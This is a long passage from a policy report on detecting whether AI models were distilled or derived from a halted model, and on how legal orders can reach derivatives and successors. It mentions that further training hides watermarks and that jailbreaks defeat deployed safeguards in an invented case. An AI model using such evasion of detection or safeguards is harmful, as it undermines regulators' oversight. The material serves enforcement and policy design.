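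5. Average the scores for each teacher and pick the teacher with the highest average.

With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Candidate | Loss of earlier version | Loss of suspect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Teacher B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

A is the more likely teacher, because the suspect model improved more over its earlier version at predicting A's answers than at predicting B's. The suspect predicts B's answers better than A's, but so did the earlier version.

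Rawat and colleagues trained 24 student models on about 1,000 answers each and kept the 19 that improved at mathematics. The method identified the right teacher out of four for all 19, while using the suspect's loss alone identified it for only two. The method also identified DeepSeek-R1, out of ten candidates, as the teacher of all seven publicly released models known to have learned from it.

Picking the most likely teacher from a list is easier than deciding whether distillation happened at all, because a method that must choose will pick a candidate even when the real teacher is not on the list. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, by Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), mainly treats the task as a choice among candidates. Its method generates artificial inputs, gives them to the student and each teacher, and picks the teacher whose outputs are most similar to the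 student's. It needs the student's weights but only ordinary access to the teachers. The experiments covered image models, so they are weak evidence about language models.

To get a yes-or-no answer, Rawat and colleagues measure the gap between the top two scores and report distillation only if that gap clearly exceeds a threshold on two sets of questions. They set the threshold using students whose teachers they knew, then tested it on a student they had left out. The test detected 13 of the 19 students. When they removed the true teacher from the list, the test produced no false matches in 19 trials. By the formula used for clean results in lineage tests, the false-match rate could still be as high as 14.6%.

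The test did worse when the threshold came from students of other teachers, giving false positives in five of the 19 trials. In four of those five, GPT-OSS-120B was the unfamiliar teacher. A regulator would therefore have to distil some students from the halted model itself to set the threshold, which is another use for a sealed copy of its weights.

The method also depends on reasoning traces, the working that many models write out before their final answers. Without R1's traces, the method's accuracy on the seven public models fell to zero. Claude now gives users only a summary of its reasoning. A regulator could order Anthropic to supply full traces for the test, but these would help only if the student's developer had obtained similar ones, as Anthropic reports several companies did.

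The investigator also needs a suitable earlier version of the model, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS had none. Rawat and colleagues substituted GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and called the result highly uncertain. Even a good earlier version does not rule out accidental exposure. If the web filled up with one chatbot's answers between the two versions, the later version might predict that chatbot's answers better without any deliberate distillation.

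The test cannot measure the scale of copying either. In one experiment, it identified the right teacher after the student had trained on only 32 answers. The 2025 paper *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* offers a way to estimate scale. Distilled models tend to assign probabilities close to 1 to each word when they answer questions from their training data, and lower probabilities when they answer new questions. An investigator with the teacher's request logs and the student's word probabilities could use this difference to estimate how many of the logged questions went into training.

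### Training comparison models

Another approach is to compare the suspect with models whose training is known. In *Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026), the investigator trains two groups of "shadow" models similar to the suspect. One group learns from the teacher's reasoning, and the other learns only from reference answers to the same questions. The investigator then measures how well the suspect predicts the teacher's reasoning and checks which group it matches more closely.

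The test detected every distilled suspect at a threshold that allows 2% false matches. Chen and Du call the study preliminary. It used one teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, and suspects based on one small Llama model. Shadow models of that size are cheap to train, but imitating a suspect with hundreds of billions of weights could cost a regulator a great deal.

### Watermarks in the teacher's outputs

A provider can prepare for distillation by watermarking its model's text. The watermark uses a secret key and the preceding tokens (words or pieces of words) to influence which of several likely tokens the model generates next. Readers don't notice the resulting pattern, but a student model trained on enough of this text learns a faint version of it.

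Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, look for the pattern using only the suspect's answers:

1. Choose a subject in which the suspect may have copied the teacher, such as mathematics.
2. Have the teacher answer 512 questions with its real key, and again with each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used in service.
3. Ask the suspect about 1,900 other questions on the same subject.
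4. Take a small unrelated model, the probe, and calculate how its weights would have to change to make each set of answers more likely. This gives one direction of change for the suspect and one for each key.
5. Remove the directions that also appear in the answers of 43 models that never learned from the watermarked text. What remains should have little to do with mathematics or ordinary English.
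6. Rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's.

If the suspect never learned from the teacher, the real key should be no more likely to come first than any decoy, so it has one chance in 1,000 of doing so. The general formula is:

*p* = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / 1,000

If four decoys beat the real key, *p* is 0.005. A threshold of 0.1% requires the real key to come first.

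Chang and colleagues tried this on 1,200 distilled students with 24 different designs, all trained on mathematical reasoning from one teacher. They compared it with an earlier test that counts the tokens the watermark favours. Watermarks that depend on more of the preceding tokens are harder to detect:

| Preceding tokens the watermark uses | Students detected by the new test | Students detected by the earlier test |
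|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

All these figures are for the 0.1% threshold. Chang and colleagues attribute most of the misses to students failing to learn the mathematics, which would make the misses less worrying. This explanation is only partly convincing, because with the three-token watermark the test caught 92% of students based on Qwen3-8B-Instruct but only 24% of those based on Qwen3-8B-Base, although the two groups were almost equally good at mathematics.

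The test's detection rate also depends on how much of the student's training data is watermarked. At a looser 1% threshold, the test caught over 90% of students when three-quarters of their training examples were watermarked, but did no better than chance when a tenth or fewer were. It is therefore better suited to finding wholesale copying than partial use. For the same reason, it is less likely to flag a model trained on a little watermarked text by accident, although the experiments did not include training on web pages.

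To detect a distilled copy, the investigator has to guess which subject it was trained on. When Chang and colleagues questioned 100 student models trained on mathematics about programming or ordinary conversation, the test detected none of them at the 0.1% threshold with the three-token watermark. A negative result in one subject therefore does not rule out that a model is a distilled copy.

Evasion is fairly easy. Further training on ordinary reasoning text hid the watermark, although compressing the students to 8 bits did not. After that training, the test detected none of the students at the same threshold, and their mathematics scores rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points. A different test that used the students' weights still detected 73% of them, but it also used the exact text they had learned from the teacher, and an investigator who had that text would have little need for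 a test.

The stated false-match rate is an average over possible keys, but a provider uses only one. At a 5% threshold, the typical key wrongly matched 4.3% of samples from models that were not copies, while the worst of 1,000 keys matched about a quarter. Some of that spread is chance, since each key was tested on only 129 samples. A regulator should test the provider's actual key on many models that are not copies before relying on it. Confirming a rate of 0.1% would take far more than 129 samples.

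A watermark must also be in place before the copying happens. Chang and colleagues note that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. Claude Fable 5 came out in June, so this test would presumably not work on its distilled copies, but it might work on copies of Fable 5.1.

A model's output sometimes contains an accidental watermark. OpenAI's o1 and o3, for example, use unusual typographic characters more often than other models do, and student models trained on their answers can do the same. Rawat and colleagues found this pattern in all four students they had trained on o1's answers. They also found it, more weakly, in three Gemma models not expected to have learned from o1, and they recommend treating it as a clue.

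The requirements and error rates differ considerably:

| Test | What the investigator needs in advance | Copies missed | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, yes-or-no test | Earlier version of the suspect, word probabilities, teachers' full reasoning, and a threshold set on known students | 6 of 19 | 0 of 19, or 5 of 19 with an unfamiliar teacher |
| Shadow models | Teacher's reasoning, word probabilities, and the means to train models like the suspect | None in a preliminary study | 2% by design |
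| Watermark, three-token version | Secret key already in use, answers under 999 decoy keys, and the right subject | 55% | 0.1% by design, averaged over keys |

### Searching two million models or testing ten

Suppose a model hub has 2 million models and 200 of them are distilled copies of a halted model. A regulator runs the three-token watermark test on all 2 million. The test detects 45% of the copies, which is 90 models, and misses 110. It also wrongly matches 0.1% of the other 1,999,800 models, or about 2,000. Only 90 of the roughly 2,090 matches, about 4.3%, are correct. An order that halted every match would stop about 22 models that are not copies for each real copy.

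The share of matches that are correct depends on the share of tested models that are copies (*c*), the share of copies that the test detects (*d*) and the false-match rate (*f*).

Share correct = *cd* / (*cd* + (1 − *c*)*f*)

Suppose the regulator instead tests only ten models, chosen because their developers had sent the halted model millions of suspicious requests. If five of the ten are copies, the same test should find 2.25 of them and produce 0.005 false matches on average, so a match is almost certainly correct.

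| Models tested | Copies among them | Expected correct matches | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2 million | 200 | 90 | 2,000 | 4.3% |
| Ten good suspects | 5 | 2.25 | 0.005 | 99.8% |
| Ten weaker suspects | 1 | 0.45 | 0.009 | 98.0% |
| Ten picked at random | 0.001 | 0.00045 | 0.01 | 4.3% |

The last row shows that a short list is not enough by itself. Ten randomly chosen models produce few false matches, but any match among them is probably wrong. Matches from a short list are more reliable only because of the other evidence that put the models on it.

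These shares also assume that the false-match rate is 0.1%. If the provider's key produced false matches five times as often, a match among the ten weaker suspects would be correct only about 91% of the time. The test would still miss many copies. Among the ten good suspects, a model that did not match would have about a 36% chance of being a copy.

The computing time supports the same conclusion. After preparing the keys, Chang and colleagues needed about 1.6 hours on one graphics processor to analyse each suspect's answers. At that rate, 2 million models would take 3.2 million hours.

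### The dispute over Kimi K3

Gordon (2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and claimed that it performed "competitively" with Fable 5. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy director, soon accused Moonshot in a post of distilling Fable to develop K3. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes the post, in which Kratsios cited unspecified "information" and described an internal platform that let Moonshot switch between ways of accessing US models to avoid detection.

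Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to do the research, distillation, training and release in 15 days, which would be a Guinness world record (Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

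Xia's dates omit 9 to 12 June, when Fable 5 was first available. They are still a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but they do not rule out a short round of training on those answers near the end of K3's development, since a developer can quickly fine-tune a model on 1,000 examples.

Outside researchers complained that there was no evidence for the claim (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). OpenAI did accuse Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September, according to Ruberry (2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

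Anthropic published more detail in September, attributing over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and showed those customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Anthropic also described how Moonshot recovered Claude's hidden reasoning from saved exchanges to use as training data.

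This is substantial evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude, although it rests on Anthropic's attribution of the accounts, and Anthropic competes with Moonshot. It is much weaker evidence for what Kratsios alleged, because the vast majority of the forwarded requests went to Claude Opus models, not Fable, and Anthropic reported no test of K3 itself. If an order covered only distilled copies of Fable 5, this evidence would not be enough to show that K3 was one.

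Because of the forwarding, anyone who tested "Kimi" through Moonshot's service during that period might have received Claude's own answers and concluded that Kimi was an excellent copy of Claude. An investigator should therefore run the suspected model's weights directly, or at least check the provider's routing logs, before treating the answers as evidence of distillation.

### How much of the danger passes to the student

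Proof of distillation does not show what the student can do. Of the 24 students that Rawat and colleagues trained, five did not improve at mathematics. Among the others, the gain depended heavily on the teacher. Qwen2.5-3B scored 39.8% on a set of hard mathematics problems before training. It reached 53.4% after learning from GPT-OSS-120B, but only 42.6% after learning from Llama 3.3 70B on the same questions.

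The student's starting ability also matters. After Chang and colleagues trained their 24 kinds of student on the same teacher's reasoning, accuracy on school mathematics problems ranged from about 1% for the smallest model to over 90% for a version of Qwen3-4B. Much of that difference probably existed before the training.

These experiments concern mathematics, and there is less public evidence about dangerous abilities. Anthropic reports from its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Its explanation, that general reasoning improves performance on almost every task, is plausible, but Anthropic gives no figures for the size of the effect. In an advisory of 8 September, the US government accused six Chinese companies of distillation. EconoTimes'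 *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's report measures how much Chinese AI depends on the practice.

Safeguards on a teacher model can limit what a student model learns. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, gave up because the safeguards made the results poor, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's model. A student trained on "Fable 5" could also have learned some of its computer security skills from the stand-in model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which only vetted customers can use.

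Neither a student nor a fine-tuned derivative inherits the original model's safeguards, so a regulator should give both the same hazard test. If a model proven to be a student of Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8 on the Firefox exploit test, the regulator would have little reason to halt it for its hacking ability. A model that succeeded nearly as often as Mythos 5 would be dangerous even if every distillation test was negative.

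## Wording an order to reach derivatives and successors

A lineage or distillation test can link a suspect model to a halted one, but the wording of the order determines whether that link brings the suspect model under the halt. Legislators and regulators have covered things made from a named product with definitions based on copying, computing power, training method, training data or ownership.

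### Copies and fine-tunes in California's SB 1047

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), has an unusually detailed definition of a derivative. It starts with a "covered model", which took more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations by a computer) and more than $100 million of computing to train. It then lists four kinds of "covered model derivative":

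- an unmodified copy;
- a copy that someone has changed after training in a way unrelated to fine-tuning;
- a copy that someone has fine-tuned, within limits on computing power and cost;
- a copy combined with other software.

The second kind is broad because the bill counts removing a model's safeguards or giving it new tools as changes. It would presumably also include merged and quantised copies. None of the four includes a distilled model, because distillation doesn't copy the weights.

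The limits on fine-tuning are odd. A fine-tuned copy is a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. If it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, the result is a new covered model. Suppose computing costs $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, the price at which 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million:

| Operations used in fine-tuning | Cost | Result under SB 1047 |
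|---|---|---|
| 10²² | $10,000 | Neither a derivative nor a covered model |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | $5 million | Neither |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | $20 million | Derivative |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | New covered model |

Read literally, the definition excludes every cheap fine-tune, and almost all fine-tunes are cheap. If computing prices fell to a third of that level, even 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost only $10 million, and the clause on fine-tuned derivatives would cover nothing. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this. The same cost condition appears in the definition of a covered model, where it makes sense, and a drafter may have just repeated it. A lawyer could argue that a fine-tuned copy with a chat interface is "combined with other software", but a court might not let that clause override the limits in the one before it.

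SB 1047 also required that, before training began, developers be able to carry out a "full shutdown". A full shutdown stops the training of a covered model, and the operation of the model and all its derivatives where they are "controlled by a developer". The bill does not define control. A developer plainly controls the weights on its own servers but not a copy that a stranger has downloaded. A model that Amazon serves under contract with the developer is a less clear case.

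Another clause went a little further, requiring companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down any machines a customer was using to train or run models. This could have stopped a stranger's copy, but only if the customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model, which is far more than it takes to run a fine-tuned copy.

According to Orrick (2024), the July 2024 version of California's SB 1047 would have let state officials, in special cases, order the modification, shutdown or deletion of models and derivatives that developers controlled. The version that passed in August would instead have let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. AGORA's *Safe and Secure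 Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lists the bill as defunct.

### One third of the training compute

The European Union also uses computing power to deal with modified models, but its purpose is to decide who has legal duties for them. Its AI Act gives the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model duties such as documenting how the model works. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act, anyone who modifies such a model, such as a hospital group that fine-tunes it, becomes a provider too if the modification takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

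For a base model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, one third is 10²⁵. A fine-tune that takes 10²² operations uses

10²² / (3 × 10²⁵) = 1/3,000, or about 0.03%

of the original compute. It would have to be 1,000 times larger just to reach the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accepts this consequence and expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

A modifier may not know how much compute the original model took, since many developers keep the figure secret. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) notes that other criteria then apply. The guidelines instead set the threshold at one third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ otherwise. Even the lower threshold is more than three times the compute used for the fine-tune in the example.

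WilmerHale describes the threshold as an indicator for a more general test of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is a poor indicator of such a change. A small amount of training might teach a capable model to write malicious software. A modifier could also use a great deal of compute to teach a model Icelandic without making it more dangerous.

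The one-third rule allocates duties between companies and does not define how far a halt extends. A drafter who borrowed it could get opposite results, depending on how the order used it. If the order covered a modified model until the modifier had used a third of the original compute, it would cover the 0.03% fine-tune, but if it bound only people who count as providers, nobody would have to switch that fine-tune off. The second result could arise under the AI Act, because Article 93 lets the Commission ask *providers* to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

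The guidelines offer a more useful way to identify successors. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything the original provider develops from one large pre-training run counts as the same model, including later fine-tuned versions. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge amount of general data. The provider's training records should show whether two versions came from the same run. Under this rule, Claude Fable 5.1 would be the same model as Fable 5 if Anthropic built both from one pre-training run, and a different model if it did not, regardless of their version numbers. Outsiders usually cannot tell, so the rule suits an order to the developer better than one to the public.

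The guidelines remain the Commission's reading of the AI Act. They do not bind the EU's courts.

### Distillation in New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature tried to cover distilled copies in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act. The version passed in 2025 defined two kinds of "frontier model". The first took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The second was any model made by "knowledge distillation" from the first kind, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

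The Act defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning (training on examples with the desired answers) that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Each part of this definition leaves something out:

- A student as large as its teacher does not count. Developers of hosted models often keep their size secret, so a reader may be unable to tell which model is larger.
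- A student that learned only its teacher's hacking skills might not have "similar" capabilities overall.
- A student of a student does not count, because the teacher has to be a frontier model of the first kind.
- A student that learned from the teacher's scores and not from its text, as Zhipu's models may have done, might not count as a product of supervised learning.

The $5 million minimum excluded many of the remaining student models because the Act counted only the cost of the final training run. A company that spent $50,000 training a Qwen model to imitate Claude would not have had to count what Alibaba spent creating Qwen.

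Most of the Act's duties, including its ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm, applied only to a "large developer". A company could become one only after spending more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A company that made only distilled copies, at $6 million each, could make 16 of them without becoming a large developer. The clause therefore mainly affected large companies that distilled their own models.

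New York has since dropped both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost condition, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the article that contained them and wrote a new one. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*), and the new definitions take effect on 1 January 2027 (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*).

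The law now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning the developer applies to an earlier model. If someone uses 10²² operations to fine-tune an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ to train, the total is above the threshold, so the result is arguably a frontier model. But the law defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and the fine-tuner used far less. On that reading, the law covers the fine-tuned model but gives nobody any duties for it.

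The new text also requires a fresh safety disclosure for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Large developers decide when a modification is substantial and explain how they decide in their own published frameworks. That may be reasonable for disclosures, but in a halt order it would let the company under the order decide when the order stopped applying.

### Deleting whatever came from misused data

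The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, has used broader wording. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos, required the company to delete any models or algorithms it had developed, in whole or in part, using biometric information from the app's users. A 2023 order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial images and the models derived from them. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received the images to delete them and anything built from them.

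"In whole or in part" sets no minimum share of the training data. A face-recognition model is covered if one photo in a million came from an Ever user. The wording is still definite, because coverage depends only on whether the company used the photos, and an inspector can look for evidence of that in its training records. The FTC doesn't have to work out how much each photo contributed. Since both companies settled, no court had to rule on the formula's breadth.

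A halt order could borrow the FTC's wording and cover "any model developed in whole or in part using the weights or outputs of model X". That would include fine-tunes, merges with a tiny share of X, distilled copies and students of those copies, with no need for thresholds. But it would also include any model trained on web pages where people had posted X's answers. For a popular chatbot, that might mean most new language models. The FTC can use such broad language because its orders apply only to the company that misused the data and, at most, to those that received the data from that company.

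### Successors to a named app

Laws against particular apps have to deal with renaming and replacement. The No TikTok on Government Devices Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, covers TikTok "or any successor application or service" that ByteDance or a company it owns develops or provides. A bill that members of the House introduced in February 2025 used the same formula for the DeepSeek app and its owner, High Flyer. Neither text defines "successor", but each at least limits the term to products from one company and its subsidiaries.

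The 2024 law that threatened TikTok with a nationwide ban applies the word "successor" to companies rather than apps. It covers apps operated by ByteDance, by TikTok, or by a successor to either that a foreign adversary controls. Officials therefore don't have to decide whether a new app resembles TikTok, but the law also covers harmless products. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, and when it took effect that month, ByteDance's video editor CapCut also went offline in the United States.

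An equivalent order against Anthropic would have stopped the small Claude Haiku along with Claude Mythos 5. It would also have missed any copy held by an unrelated company. The DeepSeek bill has this gap, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and an American company can serve the same model in its own app.

For a hosted model, "successor" could mean at least three things:

| Meaning of "successor" | How a reader could check | What it could miss |
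|---|---|---|
| The next version number in the same product line | Read the provider's announcements | The same model under a new brand name |
| The model that now answers requests for the old identifier | Send a request or read the provider's notices | A new version with its own identifier |
| A later model from the same pre-training run | Inspect the provider's records | A new model from a fresh run with the same dangerous ability |

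Google's replacement of Gemini 3.5 Flash in October 2026 fits the first two meanings of "successor", but on the public evidence, Fable 5.1 fits only the first. An order that just adds "and any successor" leaves the reader to guess which meaning applies.

### The 2026 bills in Congress

Three bills before the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. As of 4 December 2026 none was law:

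- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Schiff announced it on 3 December, according to the Targeted News Service.
- The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)) and then a discussion draft.
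- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also create a regulator with blocking powers, but no binding federal safety standards.

These bills cover a class of models, "advanced" or "frontier", and leave the choice of a specific model to a later decision. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, any developer who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have been a "frontier developer". Two higher tiers had financial thresholds. The top tier required gross revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in specified spending, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

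A compute threshold of this kind is easy to apply to a model that a large company trained from scratch, but it is a bad way to find copies of a dangerous model. A student model that took 10²⁴ operations to train is a hundred times below the threshold, however much of its teacher's hacking ability it learned. The 10²² fine-tune raises the same question as in New York about whose operations count.

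Licensing has one clear advantage over a halt order. If every advanced model needs approval before release, a successor needs its own approval, and nobody has to prove that it is a successor. Aviation works the same way, since the lack of an FAA directive against a new type of aircraft doesn't entitle the manufacturer to sell it. The advantage applies to a derivative only while it remains in the licensed class.

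The SAFE AI Act's emergency power needs particularly careful drafting because the first orders might come before any regulator has experience identifying derivatives. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue halting orders almost immediately, while most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a separate bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Like SB 1047's full shutdown, an order to one company would not stop copies outside that company's control.

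### Fair notice

US law limits how vague this wording can be. Under the fair-notice doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to the broadcasters in the Fox case, the government may not punish people under a rule without first giving them fair notice of what it requires.

The doctrine also applies when an agency's reading of its own rule is reasonable. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the company had drained old electrical transformers contaminated with toxic chemicals called PCBs, flushed them with a solvent and then distilled the solvent for reuse. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that its rules did not allow the distilling and fined the company $25,000. A federal appeals court accepted the EPA's interpretation as permissible but cancelled the fine, because a company reading the rules in good faith could not have identified that interpretation with "ascertainable certainty".

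A regulator could lose a case about AI derivatives in the same way. Even if its interpretation of "derivative" is reasonable, it might be unable to fine a developer who reasonably read the word differently. It can solve much of the problem by giving the developer notice, either by publishing its interpretation or by writing to the developer before imposing a penalty. Lineage tests are useful here because their results are strong enough to justify a letter even where they are too weak to justify an automatic halt.

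### Injunctions and Rule 65(d)

Courts hold their own orders to a stricter standard. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d) applies to injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. A regulator that went to court to enforce a halt would normally ask for an injunction, though neither an airworthiness directive nor the Commerce Department's June letter is one.

An injunction must state its reasons and its specific terms, and must itself describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires, rather than refer to the complaint or another document. In *Schmidt v. Lessard* (1974), a lower court found Wisconsin's law on committing people to mental hospitals unconstitutional and barred officials from enforcing "the present Wisconsin scheme". The Supreme Court set the order aside because it did not specify what the officials had to stop doing. The Court was concerned that people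 might be punished for contempt under an order too vague to understand.

The FAA can incorporate an Airbus alert into a directive by reference, but an injunction must not refer to other documents to identify what it covers. A judge who halts "the models identified in the regulator's letter" risks having the injunction overturned, so the injunction itself should list the models' digests.

Rule 65(d) also allows an injunction to bind only the parties, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone else with actual notice who acts in concert with them. A researcher who downloaded an open-weight model last year and has never dealt with its developer is in none of these groups, so an injunction against the developer does not bind that researcher, however well the court words "all derivatives". Binding independent holders requires a statute or a published regulation that applies to everyone.

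### Testing the three words

"Derivative" is the safest of the three words if the order defines it. Otherwise, readers could reasonably disagree about whether it covers DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is a derivative of Qwen in the narrow sense and of R1 in a looser one. If the order defined a derivative of X as a model made by altering X's weights, the distilled model would count as a derivative of Qwen but not of R1. The definition should also cover derivatives of derivatives and set the minimum share of X that a merged model must contain to count.

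Such a definition is clear even when descent is hard to prove, and the Fox decision treats clarity and proof as separate problems. The definition can still be unfair to an innocent holder. A developer may fine-tune a model whose card omits its parent, without knowing that the parent was under a halt order. To address this, the order could start penalties only once the developer knows of the link or has received notice of it.

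An order to the public that used the word "successor" without defining it would probably fail. The same wording is easier to defend in an order to one provider, because the provider knows its own product line and can ask the regulator what it meant, as Anthropic could have done about "the Covered Models". Under Rule 65(d), though, a judge would still want the order to specify which meaning applies.

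US drug law uses the phrase "substantially similar", though it looks hopelessly vague. Chemists kept slightly altering illegal drugs to make new ones that no list named, so Congress extended the ban to substances "substantially similar" to listed drugs in chemical structure, with further conditions about their effects. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must prove the seller knew either that the law controlled the substance or which substance it was, and added that this requirement reduced any vagueness problem. Unlike the drug law, the phrase "a model substantially similar to Mythos 5" does not specify which features to compare.

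A patent case shows how courts handle products modified to escape an order. In *TiVo v. EchoStar* (2011), a court had found that EchoStar's television recorders infringed TiVo's patent and had issued an injunction listing the recorders by model number. The injunction prohibited EchoStar from selling the listed models and any others that were "only colorably different", meaning different only in appearance. It also ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function in most of the listed recorders already in customers' homes. EchoStar instead left the recorders working and sent out new software that it believed avoided the patent.

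On the first part of the order, the appeals court told the trial judge to compare the specific features that had infringed the patent with the features that replaced them, not the products as a whole. It upheld the finding of contempt on the second part, which required EchoStar to disable recording on the listed models, whatever software they ran. The court also rejected EchoStar's objection that this second part was vague or too broad, because the company should have raised it in an earlier appeal.

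An order that names a model and requires the provider to stop serving it is like the second part, and adding a new classifier does not release the provider from it. An order that extends to similar models is like the first part, and it must identify the dangerous feature so that other models can be compared with the named one. For Mythos 5, that feature might be its ability to write working exploits. The government's letter of 12 June named the models but did not identify a dangerous feature, so a court could not have used the letter to decide whether another model was similar enough.

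## Drafting and testing an applicability statement for an AI model

A drafter can avoid the main gap in Commerce's June letter by finding the dangerous feature first and choosing the names afterwards.

Suppose an invented company, Northmere, released a language model called Heron 4 on 1 October 2026. Customers can use it through Northmere's service, and anyone can download the weights. Officials suspect Heron 4 is unusually good at writing exploits. Northmere's previous model, Heron 3, came from a separate pre-training run.

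### Locating the hazard

The regulator should test the model in several arrangements before writing anything. The results for Heron 4 might be:

| What inspectors test | Attempts that produce a working exploit |
|---|---|
| Heron 4's weights without safeguards | 80% |
| Northmere's service, ordinary requests | 2% |
| Northmere's service, with a known jailbreak | 62% |
| Heron 3's weights without safeguards | 8% |

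The ability is in Heron 4's weights, and Northmere's safeguards block it only until someone uses the jailbreak. The order has to cover the weights because anyone can download them and run them without safeguards. If Northmere had kept the weights on its own servers, the better target would be the weights in combination with the faulty safeguards, and repairing the classifier could end the halt. If Heron 3 had scored 78%, halting Heron 4 alone would achieve little.

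A jailbreak does not always justify a halt. After the June order, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skilled work the attack still needs, and how easily other people could find the technique. It pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. The criteria are sensible, but a regulator would want its own version because Anthropic is drafting the framework with other companies whose products it would cover.

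The order should state the finding in a sentence, such as "Without safeguards, Heron 4 produces working exploits in 80% of attempts on the test in Annex 5." A court could then compare a later model with Heron 4 on that feature.

### Names, identifiers and digests

The order next lists the developer, the model's name and every identifier that selects the model, on Northmere's service and on other companies' clouds. Each identifier needs a date, because an alias can later be switched to a different model. Adding "under any name" keeps the model covered if it is renamed.

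Sun and colleagues recommend examples and explicit exclusions to prevent disputes over borderline cases. For Heron 4, the most useful exclusion is that the order does not apply to Heron 3.

An annex lists the digests of the weight files and of any quantised versions that Northmere or others have already published. Sun and colleagues also advise that a legal definition should set the outer boundary and leave detailed classifications to secondary documents, which officials can update without reopening the law. A regulator can likewise update an annex without reopening the order.

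### Derivatives and the burden of proof

The order should define a derivative by how it was made, and use a lineage test only as evidence. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a now-defunct export rule on chips and model weights, is a partial precedent. Its provision on foreign-made weights included weights that had been trained further or modified through "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". Listing the common methods makes the rule easier to read, and "other techniques" covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

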